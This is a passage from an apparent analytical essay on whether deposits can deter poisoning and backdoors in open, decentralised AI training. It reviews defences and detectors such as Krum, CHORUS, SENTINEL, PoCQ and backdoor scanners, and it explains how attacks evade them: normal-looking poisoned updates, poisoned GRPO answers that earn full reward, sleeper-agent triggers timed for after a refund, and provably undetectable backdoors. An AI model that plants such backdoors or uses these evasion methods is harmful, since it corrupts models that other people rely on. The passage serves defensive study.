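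This is reasonable in OVIG, because the owner chooses the data and suspects only the provider. The method suits open runs in which organisers assign the text, because it would catch a contributor who trained on something else. It helps much less with crowdsourced datasets and federated learning, where contributors bring their own data. Committee members would also need to see that data to repeat the training, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not keep it private.

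Exact re-computation also limits open runs because it requires every contributor to follow the same training procedure, whereas Gauntlet pays contributors more if they find a better way to train. A system can't easily reward contributors for changing the procedure and also take their deposits for doing so.

### Limiting the influence of unusual updates

Organisers who can't verify how contributors made their updates can still compare the updates with one another. Robust aggregation combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of unusual ones. Krum and the trimmed mean are two early examples. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) credits Krum to a 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues and describes it as the first such rule for distributed training that could withstand arbitrary manipulation.

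Suppose five participants propose changes to one parameter. The honest ones propose +0.08, +0.10, +0.11 and +0.14, and an attacker proposes −1.90.

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. With n participants and at most f attackers, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest updates, which here means the nearest two. The update +0.10 is 0.01 and 0.02 away from its nearest two, so its score is 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005, the lowest of the five. The attacker's score is about 7.9.

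| Rule | Combined change |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.294 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.097 |
| Krum | +0.100 |
| Average of the four honest updates | +0.108 |

The attacker reverses the plain average but barely affects the other two results. With the trimmed mean, the result stays between 0.097 and 0.117 whatever value the attacker sends. In a real model, the trimmed mean is calculated separately for each parameter, while Krum compares whole updates.

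Both rules rely on honest updates resembling one another. A hospital with unusual patients may send an update that looks like an attack, and discarding it loses information the model could not have learned elsewhere. Krum discards all but one update, which helps explain why it did worse than plain averaging when Commey and colleagues tested both with 30% of participants malicious. Onobhayedo and Oamen cite a 2024 analysis by Peng and colleagues in which plain averaging also did better than specialised rules when attackers used wrong labels and participants had very different data. An attacker can also build an update that resembles the honest ones.

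### Testing what a model has learned

More recent defences test an update's behaviour. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) presents CHORUS, a system for organisations that want to train a language model together without pooling their data or relying on a central server. Each participant trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a fixed model, and exchanges it with a few neighbours in every round. The participant then averages its own adapter with those it accepts.

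The attacker in their experiments planted a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. Such refusals are hard to recognise as an attack because a well-behaved model also refuses some requests. In one series of runs with 16 participants, a single attacker and no defence, the attack success rate stayed near normal for about twelve rounds and then rose sharply, reaching 78% for the worst-affected honest participant. Honest participants never trained on a poisoned example, but they spread the backdoor by averaging it into their own adapters and passing it on.

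CHORUS applies two tests to every adapter before a participant uses it.

1. **Copying a refusal.** The participant gives the model a few example questions and answers. In one example, a question containing an unusual word gets a refusal. The model then receives a new question with the same word. Backdoored models copy the refusal much more readily than clean ones, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. A participant flags an adapter that refuses more than 25% of 30 such prompts, and everyone who received the adapter votes on it.
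2. **Looking for a memorised answer.** Participants collect phrases that the adapter keeps producing, then measure how much more likely it becomes to produce each phrase after seeing it in a prompt. In a clean model the likelihood rises a lot. In a model that has memorised the phrase it hardly changes, because it was already high.

In the second test, participants use their own adapters for comparison. In one case, showing the attacker's refusal to the honest participants' models raised the refusal's log-probability per token by 1.07, while showing it to the attacker's model lowered it by 0.08. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the increase in log-probability is less than a tenth of the increase with the participant's own adapter.

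Biswas and colleagues tested CHORUS with two language models and two datasets, repeating each combination three times. Without a defence, the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours averaged between 48% and 63%. With CHORUS, the rate was at most 2.2%, about the same as when the researchers told honest participants who the attacker was. CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round and rejected between 0.1% and 4.7% of honest ones. AlignIns, a method that looks for adapters unlike the rest, rejected more than a third of honest adapters and still missed between 3% and 25% of the attacker's.

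The two tests compensate for each other's weaknesses. In the setting where Biswas and colleagues tried them separately, each caught only 90% to 92% of the attacker's adapters. The first works immediately but weakens as the backdoor becomes established, while the second needs a few rounds to collect phrases. When an attacker trained an adapter specifically to pass the first test, it eventually passed, but the second test still caught it. The researchers ran that experiment only once.

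These results are strong, but Biswas and colleagues tested only backdoors that cause refusals. The first test counts refusals, so it has no obvious way to detect a backdoor that runs an attacker's command, like the one Hu and colleagues planted. The tests also made training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long.

CHORUS also requires most of each participant's neighbours to be honest. The researchers tested it with up to three attackers among the 16 participants, but placed them so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour. If 20% of a large network were malicious and each participant had three random neighbours, about 10% of participants would have two or three malicious ones. In an open network, an attacker could try to surround chosen participants with Sybil identities.

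CHORUS involves no money, so its mistakes do little harm. At the highest error rate, a neighbour would wrongly reject about one of an honest participant's adapters over the 24 rounds. The neighbour then averages one fewer adapter. If it excludes a participant for repeated failures, that participant can return later. The same error rate would be much harder to accept if every rejection also cost the participant a deposit.

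### Monitoring a model split between participants

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL, published in March 2026, for runs like Agora, in which each participant holds only some of the model's layers. Krum and the trimmed mean can't protect the signals that pass between layers, because each signal must go to the next participant rather than into an average. Checkers could recompute everything, but in the researchers' comparison this halved training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens per second.

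SENTINEL sends all signals between layers through trusted verifier computers, which check the intermediate results passed forward through the model and the gradients passed back. Each verifier keeps a running average of recent signals and compares each new one with it using four distance measures. It sets the thresholds from the normal spread of these distances and adjusts them to keep false alarms rare. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. Otherwise, the system bans a participant after five violations and removes one violation from the record after 100 clean steps. A verifier that finds a bad signal also alerts those further along, so they don't flag honest participants who received it.

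The researchers report F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of flagged participants who are really malicious, and recall is the share of malicious participants that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If SENTINEL flags every attacker, and one in nine of the participants it flags is honest, its F1 score is 94%. In the main experiment, 128 participants trained a 600-million-parameter model, and a quarter of the participants at each stage were malicious. The table shows some of the 24 attacks. A higher loss means a worse model.

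| What the attackers sent | F1 | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros in place of intermediate results | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Intermediate results from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Gradients with the direction reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

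F1 exceeded 90% for 16 of the attacks and was between 85% and 89% for another four. SENTINEL missed the remaining four completely, but they did little damage. Dolatabadi and colleagues also proved, under simplified conditions, that if attackers stay below the threshold, they can move the trained model away from a good solution only in proportion to that threshold.

SENTINEL performed worse in harder tests. When 37.5% of participants were malicious and used a mixture of attacks, F1 ranged from 87% to 90%. For a 4-billion-parameter model with 176 participants, F1 was about 80%, and nearly a third of the attackers escaped detection. The final loss was still close to normal, at 3.71 compared with 3.67. In one test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, five of the eight participants SENTINEL flagged were honest, so slashing everyone it flagged would have punished more honest participants than attackers.

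The design also relies on a good deal of trust. The organisers must run the verifiers, and honest participants must hold the first and last layers. Everyone must be honest for the first 1,000 training steps, and fewer than half of the participants at each stage can be malicious. The organisers could meet the first three conditions by using their own computers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that starting a run under central control is normal practice. Detection became less precise when more than 60% of the attackers acted at once.

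SENTINEL is designed to stop attackers from disrupting training, and it explicitly leaves backdoors to other defences. Its finding that undetected attacks do little harm concerns the model's general quality, so it is not evidence that the model is safe from backdoors.

### Admitting only known contributors

Organisers can avoid some of these problems by deciding who takes part. Nous Research, which develops open AI models, did this at first with Psyche, its network for training models across the internet. The company's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* stated that computing power on the test network would be whitelisted "to begin with", so only approved machines could join. The first run on that network trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, and was the largest distributed pretraining run up to that time, according to the company's *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Nous Research saw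 the restriction as temporary, and its plan in *Democratizing AI* leads from a "permissioned testnet" to full decentralisation.

INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on computers around the world, had few enough contributors for its developers to list them individually. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks 26 of them for computing power. Some are companies, such as Hugging Face, but many appear only under online handles. An organiser can stop working with someone known only by a handle, but would find it hard to sue them. The acknowledgements also don't include what checks, if any, the developers made, so the list is better evidence that the group was small than that its members were carefully vetted.

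If organisers verify contributors' legal identities, a banned contributor can't simply return with a new account, so losing future work becomes a real penalty. Contracts can require contributors to keep records of where their data came from and to allow inspections. Legal liability can also put more of a contributor's money at risk than they could afford to lock up in a deposit, and it doesn't end when organisers return the deposit. That matters for backdoors, which may remain hidden until long after the training run.

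Deposits could also be cheaper for contributors whose identity is known. At the rate Rasmusen gave for performance bonds, a surety company would charge a known contributor around 120 a year for a bond of 20,000, while an anonymous contributor would have to lock up the full amount. This assumes that the company would cover poisoning at the same price as building work, which is far from certain because the damage is so hard to detect.

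Becker's condition applies to liability too, because liability deters only people who expect to get caught. Someone has to discover the poisoning, trace it to a contributor, and prove that it was deliberate or careless. Tracing is difficult if the organisers have kept only averaged updates, and impossible if they never saw the individual ones. Commitments like those in OVIG would help, since they stop contributors from later denying what they sent. A lawsuit may also achieve little against someone who is in another country or has no money.

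Vetting also can't rule out a dishonest employee or a hacker at an approved organisation. Biswas and colleagues considered organisations with medical, financial or legal records, which would probably know one another, yet one compromised member was enough to spread a backdoor. Souly and colleagues noted that hired contractors pose the same risk.

The main drawback of vetting is that it makes participation less open. Lidin and colleagues present Covenant-72B as a step towards making open participation "the default mechanism" for building large models. Newcomers could join its training run partway through. A whitelist excludes people who need to remain anonymous or can't produce the right documents. It also lets the organisers exclude anyone else, including competitors and critics.

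How much the cost of vetting matters depends on the size of each contribution. If an identity check and a contract cost $50 per person, that is trivial for a participant who supplies eight B200 processors for weeks. It would make no sense for someone who adds a single film review to Harris and Waggoner's model, because adding a review cost at most 26 cents.

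## Whether poisoning can be detected before the deposit is returned

Organisers can slash a deposit only if someone recognises the contribution as harmful before the money is returned. In the deterrence condition, p is the probability that this happens. The case for deposits depends on p being reasonably high, which it often is for crude attacks, but the evidence for backdoors is much less encouraging.

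### Why a good score proves little

A validation score is an average over ordinary inputs, which rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small language model learned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the poisoned version, a short phrase at the start of the prompt made the model follow the user's wrong suggestion almost every time. Without the phrase, it still answered about 88% of questions correctly, as it would have without the backdoor.

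A larger validation set hardly helps. Suppose the organisers test the model on 10,000 questions, and the phrase occurs in one ordinary question in a million. The chance that the test contains the phrase is about 1%. Even if it does, one extra wrong answer lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice.

### Poisoned answers that earned full reward

The same weakness appears when contributors supply generated answers. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) attacked Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that developers often use to improve a model's reasoning. The researchers work at the University of Neuchâtel and Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training. In one version of the shared training they studied, a round works as follows.

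1. The participants' models write a total of 12 answers to each question, and everyone receives all of them.
2. A simple program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it has the right format and the correct final result, and 0 otherwise.
3. Each participant trains its own model on all the answers. The model becomes more likely to write answers that scored above the group's average, and less likely to write those that scored below it.

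The strength of the push in step 3 is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The same number applies to every word of the answer, so if an attacker adds an irrelevant sentence to a correct solution, training reinforces that sentence along with the calculation.

If three of the 12 answers are poisoned and all three have the correct final result, their influence depends on how well the honest models perform.

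| Correct answers among the nine honest ones | Advantage of each correct answer | Poisoned share of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.58 | 33% |
| 9 | 0 | 25% |

Poisoning is most effective early in training, when honest models still get most questions wrong. This fits the finding that attackers need more poisoned answers as the honest models improve.

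In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious. The models were small Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues ran each attack five times, for 100 rounds, and tried two defences.

| What the attacker planted | Effect on honest models without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the explanation | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
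| Use of the attacker's code library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Failed | Failed at first, but the models unlearned the error after about round 50 |
| Needlessly long answers | More than double the usual length | Failed | Failed |

The poisoned answers still received the full reward because the program checked only the format and the final result. A contract that returned deposits for rewarded answers would have returned the attacker's deposit every time. Hiding the correct results from participants didn't help, since the attacker's own model could usually work them out.

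The probability check works when all participants have the same model. Each participant tests whether every token in a received answer was among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. An out-of-place phrase fails this test, but a wrong answer such as "2 + 2 = 5" can pass because "5" is a likely enough token after "2 + 2 =".

The other defence uses a separate 14-billion-parameter model as a judge, which writes a criticism of each answer before accepting or rejecting the answer. Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers, which were correct and came from the trained model itself. These answers would make the finished model more expensive to run. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit, which would have to suit the task.

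The judge accepted only 3.75% of answers with the planted phrase and 1.54% of those with the false sum, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good honest solutions. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge rejected only 4% of the honest solutions but accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. When the models in training acted as their own judges, they ended up accepting everything, because they received no reward for rejecting a poisoned answer.

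None of the simulated attackers tried to get around the defences, for example by adding text that manipulates the judge. Exact re-computation would be harder to fool, and Blagoev and colleagues think it could be a perfect defence. But all participants would need to use identical models, run software that gives identical results on every machine, and publish the random numbers they use. The researchers knew of no such system that already paid its participants.

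### Updates built to look normal

Some detectors examine the updates themselves, and an attacker can design updates to pass them. *PoCQ* (Proof of Contribution Quality; Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes such a detector for hospitals that train a model together without a central server. It penalises participants by suspending or removing them rather than taking deposits, but it has to solve the same detection problem.

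1. Each participant publishes a hash of its update, along with the size of the change to each of the model's four weight matrices.
2. The system assigns the update to between four and six validators, who receive it only after everyone has published their hashes. Nobody can therefore adjust an update after seeing the others from that round.
3. Each validator compares the update with the others it holds. It rejects the update if at least two of the four sizes are more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it. It also rejects an update that points clearly in the opposite direction to the median.
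4. The validator publishes its vote and the measurements behind it, so that others can check them.

PoCQ permanently removes a participant only for provable violations, such as copying someone else's update exactly or casting a vote that contradicts the published measurements. Unusual updates lead to a temporary suspension, because honest participants with unusual data can produce them too.

The researchers tested PoCQ on images of colon tissue, with 20 participants whose data differed. Four of them were malicious.

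| Attack | Poisoned updates excluded | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.6% |
| Random noise | 93% | 76.8% |
| Reversed direction | 91% | 77.2% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 76.4% |
| Min-Max | 5% | 76.3% |
| LIE ("a little is enough") | 0% | 76.7% |

The last three attacks use knowledge of the honest updates to stay within the normal range. The LIE updates looked more normal than the honest ones. Their average similarity to the median direction was 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates (1 means the same direction). Honest updates vary because participants' data vary, while the attacker can aim close to the average.

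Abed and colleagues acknowledge this low sensitivity as a limitation, but reasonably note that they gave the attackers a complete view of the honest updates, which PoCQ would not reveal in practice, and that the missed attacks still did little damage. Stricter detection can also do more harm than the attack. A rival system, LBFL, excluded 96% of the Min-Max updates, but also 78% of the honest ones. However, Abed and colleagues measured only the model's accuracy, so their results don't show that an undetected backdoor would do as little damage.

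These differences in detection greatly change the deposit required. In the earlier example with an outside gain of 1,000, a deposit of about 65 would be enough at a detection rate of 93%, if detection also prevents the gain. If the detection rate is 0%, no deposit is large enough.

Abed and colleagues state two other limits of PoCQ. It fails once attackers make up half of the participants, because they can then shift the median. With eight attackers who reversed their updates, accuracy was still 77.6%, but with ten it fell to 13.2%, and PoCQ excluded 96% of honest updates. PoCQ also fails to catch participants who copy someone else's update and change it slightly. These participants did no measurable harm to the model, but in a paid system they would collect rewards for work they hadn't done.

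### Backdoors on rare inputs

An attacker can also target inputs too rare for anyone to test. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, call such attacks edge-case backdoors. In one experiment, attackers taught an image classifier to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The ordinary training and test images included no Southwest planes, so the test results did not reveal the attack. In another experiment, attackers taught a model to classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

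Across several tasks, the attacks worked when only 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. Attackers who manipulated their updates directly could get past all five defences tested, including Krum. Krum sometimes helped the attackers by selecting the poisoned update and discarding the honest ones. When honest participants also had correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected their updates. Adding enough random noise to the shared model stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy, especially on the rare planes.

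Wang and colleagues also proved three results about backdoors. Their theorem starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small alteration that makes a model give the wrong answer. If such alterations exist for the inputs an attacker wants to target, then changing the weights W of a single layer to some W′ can produce the wrong answers without any alteration. The model's answers on the other examples stay the same. The size of the change is limited:

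‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √k / ρ

Here ε is the size of the alteration, k is the number of targeted inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to the examples are. Image classifiers are generally vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the theorem suggests that backdoors are hard to rule out. But it applies to a simple type of network, and the layer must have at least as many units as there are examples, which is unrealistic for a large dataset. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and a contributor would still have to move the shared model to those weights.

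Checking whether a network matches a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. This is a worst-case result, so many actual backdoors may still be easy to find.

The third result shows that a backdoor can occupy such a tiny part of the input space that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. For example, a network could output zero unless the average brightness of an image exceeds 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an image has 784 pixels with random brightness, the chance of exceeding that threshold is less than one in 10⁴². Below the threshold the output is constant, so the search has no gradient to follow. (The paper's proof sketch uses a threshold of 0.5, which half of all random images would exceed, but the argument works with a higher one.) Wang and colleagues built such networks by hand, however,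 and backdoors that models learn from poisoned data may leave more detectable traces.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to prove a stronger result. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on its own data and finds it accurate, but the company secretly sells customers a way to guarantee approval by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

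One theorem covers a bank that can test the model on any inputs but doesn't examine its code or weights. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input has a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the key, finding even one input on which the altered model differs from the original is computationally infeasible. The theorem holds for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who inspects the model's code might still notice the signature check.

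The other main theorem covers a bank that can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method, except that it secretly chooses the starting numbers that are supposed to be random. Detecting the backdoor would then require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The researchers prove this for a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, and they prove a similar result for another kind.

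Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this kind of result to deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish their backdoored models from clean ones. The result applies only to networks that meet several conditions, including a first layer of random weights that training never changes. It also covers only one kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical.

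In all these proofs, the attacker carries out the training. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoors planted through poisoned data could probably be detected, because statistical methods can often find traces of them. Their results therefore don't show that p must be zero for crowdsourced data. They are more relevant when an outside provider trains the whole model, as in the design by Su and colleagues. If the settings fixed by the owner in that design include the random numbers, the provider can't use the second kind of backdoor without failing the re-computation.

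*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who affects training only through the labels on poisoned examples can't teach the model a backdoor rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. The model learns from those labels which inputs should trigger the backdoor, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule.

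In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers and defenders each had 10,000 examples with the trigger. For a simple secret rule, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. For a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than guessing.

Kaneko assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which organisers usually lack until something has gone wrong. The result can therefore help them investigate an incident, but not discover that a model has a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who alter the weights directly, so it doesn't cover participants in federated learning who send manipulated updates.

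### When nobody can see the individual updates

Even when organisers know that a training round contained a harmful update, they may be unable to tell who sent it. Some federated systems, such as the design by Onobhayedo and Oamen, use secure aggregation, which masks individual updates and reveals only their sum. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number. One adds it to their update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

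Suppose A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3. The first participant in each pair adds the number.

| Participant | Actual update | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|
| A, honest | +0.10 | +7.10 |
| B, honest | +0.12 | −1.88 |
| C, malicious | −0.90 | −5.90 |
| Total | −0.68 | −0.68 |

The server can calculate the total, −0.68, but can't identify C as the cause of the problem. (Real systems use much larger random numbers, so the masked values reveal nothing.) The organisers can then slash everyone's deposit, as Dong and colleagues do after a failed vote, or nobody's. If the damage lowers a measurable score, they could compare scores across many rounds and look for a participant whose rounds score unusually badly. This doesn't work for a backdoor that leaves the score unchanged.

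Organisers can still partly protect the model without inspecting individual updates. Sun and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that limiting the size of updates and adding noise largely stopped enlarged backdoor updates. However, these measures don't identify anyone whose deposit the organisers could take. PoCQ keeps updates attributable by showing each one to a few validators, so its participants give up some of the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

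### Backdoors that surface after the refund

A backdoor can also stay dormant until the attacker has the deposit back. The agents that Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned behaved normally until the system date reached 2026. Models that switch to harmful behaviour under such a condition are usually called *sleeper agents*, and according to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they can pass standard safety evaluations. Contributors need to know when they will get their money back, so an attacker can choose a later trigger date. An attacker with a secret trigger phrase can wait until the deposit is returned before using it.

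Organisers could hold deposits for longer than the week that Harris and Waggoner suggested as a minimum, but honest contributors would also wait longer for their money. The table uses the deposit of 1,990 from the earlier example and a reward of 10 for each contribution. It shows the cost to someone who contributes once a week and could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money.

| Lock-up period | Lost interest per contribution | Total locked up at any time |
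|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.91 | 1,990 |
| 13 weeks | 24.88 | 25,870 |
| 52 weeks | 99.50 | 103,480 |

At 13 weeks, the lost interest is already more than twice the reward. Organisers would have to pay much more or accept that only wealthy contributors could take part.

A long lock-up gives researchers time to improve their detectors and users time to report strange behaviour. If it lasts until the organisers retire the model, an attacker can't avoid the penalty by waiting. But the lost interest alone won't deter someone who expects to gain 1,000, since even a full year's lock-up costs them only 99.50 in interest.

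### Whether audits and better detectors can raise p

Supporters of deposits can reply that organisers can examine a random sample of contributions more carefully instead of relying on a validation score. The larger the sample, the higher the chance of catching an attacker.

Auditing a sample works best when an attack needs many examples. Suppose an attacker submits 250 poisoned examples and the organisers audit 1% of all submissions. If the auditors recognise half of the poisoned examples they see, they have a 71% chance of catching at least one. If they recognise only one in a hundred, the chance falls to 2.5%. Audits therefore depend on the auditors' ability to recognise poison. Auditors may also miss examples that are harmful only in combination with others, as Clarke and colleagues found. Catching one example costs the attacker one deposit, though it may lead the organisers to search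 for similar ones.

Detectors that examine the finished model have improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner tries to extract memorised poisoned examples from a model, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

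Other methods can find clues to a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to a special marker containing the word "deployment". The scanner's top suggestions included phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but they would have led an investigator to look for triggers related to deployment.

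Without running the suspect model, Khilar's method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, and compares this with the changes in several clean models. On two small models, its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to evade this measurement, and the backdoors in those models worked as well as before. But that attacker controlled the training, which someone who only submits data does not, so the results on ordinary backdoors may be the better guide for crowdsourced data.

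It is unclear how far such results extend to larger models and more complex behaviour. Khilar cites a finding from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, that detection methods based on weights become much less reliable on large, complex models. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also warns that backdoors in agents are harder to detect, because the attacker can interfere with a sequence of decisions instead of a single output. The tests of CHORUS covered only backdoors that cause refusals.

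If a scanner finds the trigger, organisers of a crowdsourced dataset can search the stored contributions for it and see who submitted the ones that contain it. They would have to keep a record linking each contribution to its deposit, and run the scanner before refunding deposits or releasing the model. With a detection rate of 36 in 41, a deposit of about 129 would deter an attacker with an outside gain of 1,000. But that rate comes from backdoors that researchers selected for a test. An attacker who knows which scanner the organisers use can choose a trigger that it tends to miss, which could make p far lower.

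## Whether a deposit deters the attackers who matter

If a detector caught 90% of poisoned contributions before the organisers returned the deposits, some attackers would give up, but others would still find poisoning worthwhile. Whether a deposit deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain, whose money is at risk, and whether the attacker cares about money at all.

### Who sends harmful material

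The easiest contributors to deter are lazy or fraudulent ones, who send random or copied answers to get paid without doing the work. Suppose honest work pays 10 and takes time and effort worth 5. Cheating saves that 5, but a detector that catches 90% of bad work removes 9 of the 10 in expected pay, so cheating earns less than honest work even without a deposit. If the detector catches only 30%, a deposit of 7 is enough to deter cheating.

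A competitor may want a model to favour its products. Marketers already publish material online to influence what AI models say about their brands, and Digiday notes that rivals can use the same techniques to damage a brand. If a successful attack is worth 50,000 to the competitor, the deposit has to be about 55,500 to deter the attack, or about 5,500 if detection also stops the poison from working. A company also has a reputation to lose and assets that a court could reach, but these deter it only if someone could connect it to the anonymous account.

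A criminal group might use a backdoor to steal passwords or money. If its outside gain is 1 million, the same two figures rise to about 1.1 million and 111,000. Criminals who want money should respond to a large enough deposit. A government that wants access to another country's computers may not put a price on that access, and can treat lost deposits as a cost of the operation.

Activists may want to damage the model for its own sake and accept lost deposits as a cost of the protest. A deposit limits how many poisoned documents they can afford to submit, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop. If 1,000 supporters contribute $10 each, they can submit 10,000 documents at a deposit of $1 per document, even if the organisers slash every deposit.

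Poisoned data or model updates may come from an honest participant whose machine an attacker has taken over. The attacker loses nothing when the organisers slash the owner's deposit, so no deposit can deter them. At most, a deposit gives owners a reason to secure their machines.

### What 250 poisoned documents would cost

A backdoor may need very few documents, so a deposit on each document may put little of the attacker's money at risk, even though it seems to make large attacks expensive. For example, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues. If honest contributors supply 10 million documents and the deposit is $1 per document, the attacker risks $250 while honest contributors lock up $10 million.

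If an attacker needs n documents and honest contributors supply N, honest contributors must lock up N/n dollars for every dollar the attacker risks. Here the ratio is 40,000. To make the attacker risk $1 million, the organisers would have to require a deposit of $4,000 per document, and honest contributors would lock up $40 billion. At 5% annual interest, locking up that money for a week would cost them about $38 million.

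Honest contributors don't need all of that money at once. If the documents arrive evenly over a year and the organisers return each deposit after a week, about $770 million is locked up at any time, though the total interest is still $38 million. The attacker can spread out the work too. Sending five poisoned documents a week takes only $20,000 at a time, but the attacker still loses $4,000 for each document the organisers catch.

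The ratio also gets worse as the dataset grows, because the attacker still needs only 250 documents. With 100 million honest documents, contributors would have to lock up $400 billion to put the same $1 million of the attacker's money at risk.

Other attacks need more poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues used roughly 500,000 to plant a backdoor that survived further training, so a deposit of $1 per document would put $500,000 at risk. An attacker who wants to make the model worse in general has to poison a share of the data, and 1% of this dataset is about 100,000 documents. A deposit per document is therefore a much greater obstacle to this kind of attack than to a simple backdoor, even though general damage is easier to detect.

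Supporters of deposits might reply that the organisers can require a deposit for each account, or raise the deposit with each additional document from the same account. Suppose the 10 million documents come from 1 million people who send ten each. The table compares three rules under which these people lock up the same total amount of money.

| Deposit rule | Honest contributors lock up | Attacker with one account risks | Attacker with 250 accounts risks |
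|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per document | $10 million | $250 | $250 |
| $10 per account | $10 million | $10 | $2,500 |
| 10 cents times the square of the number of documents | $10 million | $6,250 | $25 |

Under the rule based on the square, an attacker with Sybil identities can send one document from each of 250 accounts and risk only $25, although sending all 250 from one account would require a deposit of $6,250. An honest contributor deposits $10. Under the charge per account, the attacker can send everything from one account and risk only $10. A limit of ten documents per account would raise that only to $250, the same as under the fixed rate, because the attacker could open 25 accounts.

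Attackers gain nothing from splitting or combining their accounts only if the deposit is a fixed amount per document. A rate that rises with the number of documents can work if the organisers verify that each account belongs to a different person, but then contributors can no longer be anonymous.

### An offender can lose only what others can reach

A deposit is also a limited penalty because it is usually the most an anonymous contributor can lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 like liability of $30,000, since the court can't collect the rest. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

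Deterrence in open training depends on how much money the organisers can take from an attacker. If nobody knows who is behind an account, its owner can lose only the deposit and any unpaid rewards, however rich they are.

Shavell's analysis applies most directly to careless contributors, who pass on poisoned data without meaning to. In his model, a person chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise:

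x + q(x) · min(y, h)

Suppose a contributor can spend $50 on screening data, which reduces the chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The screening prevents $500 of expected harm, so it is well worth doing. But if the contributor can lose only a $1,000 deposit, screening reduces their expected loss by just $5. The deposit would have to be more than $10,000 to give the contributor a financial reason to screen the data.

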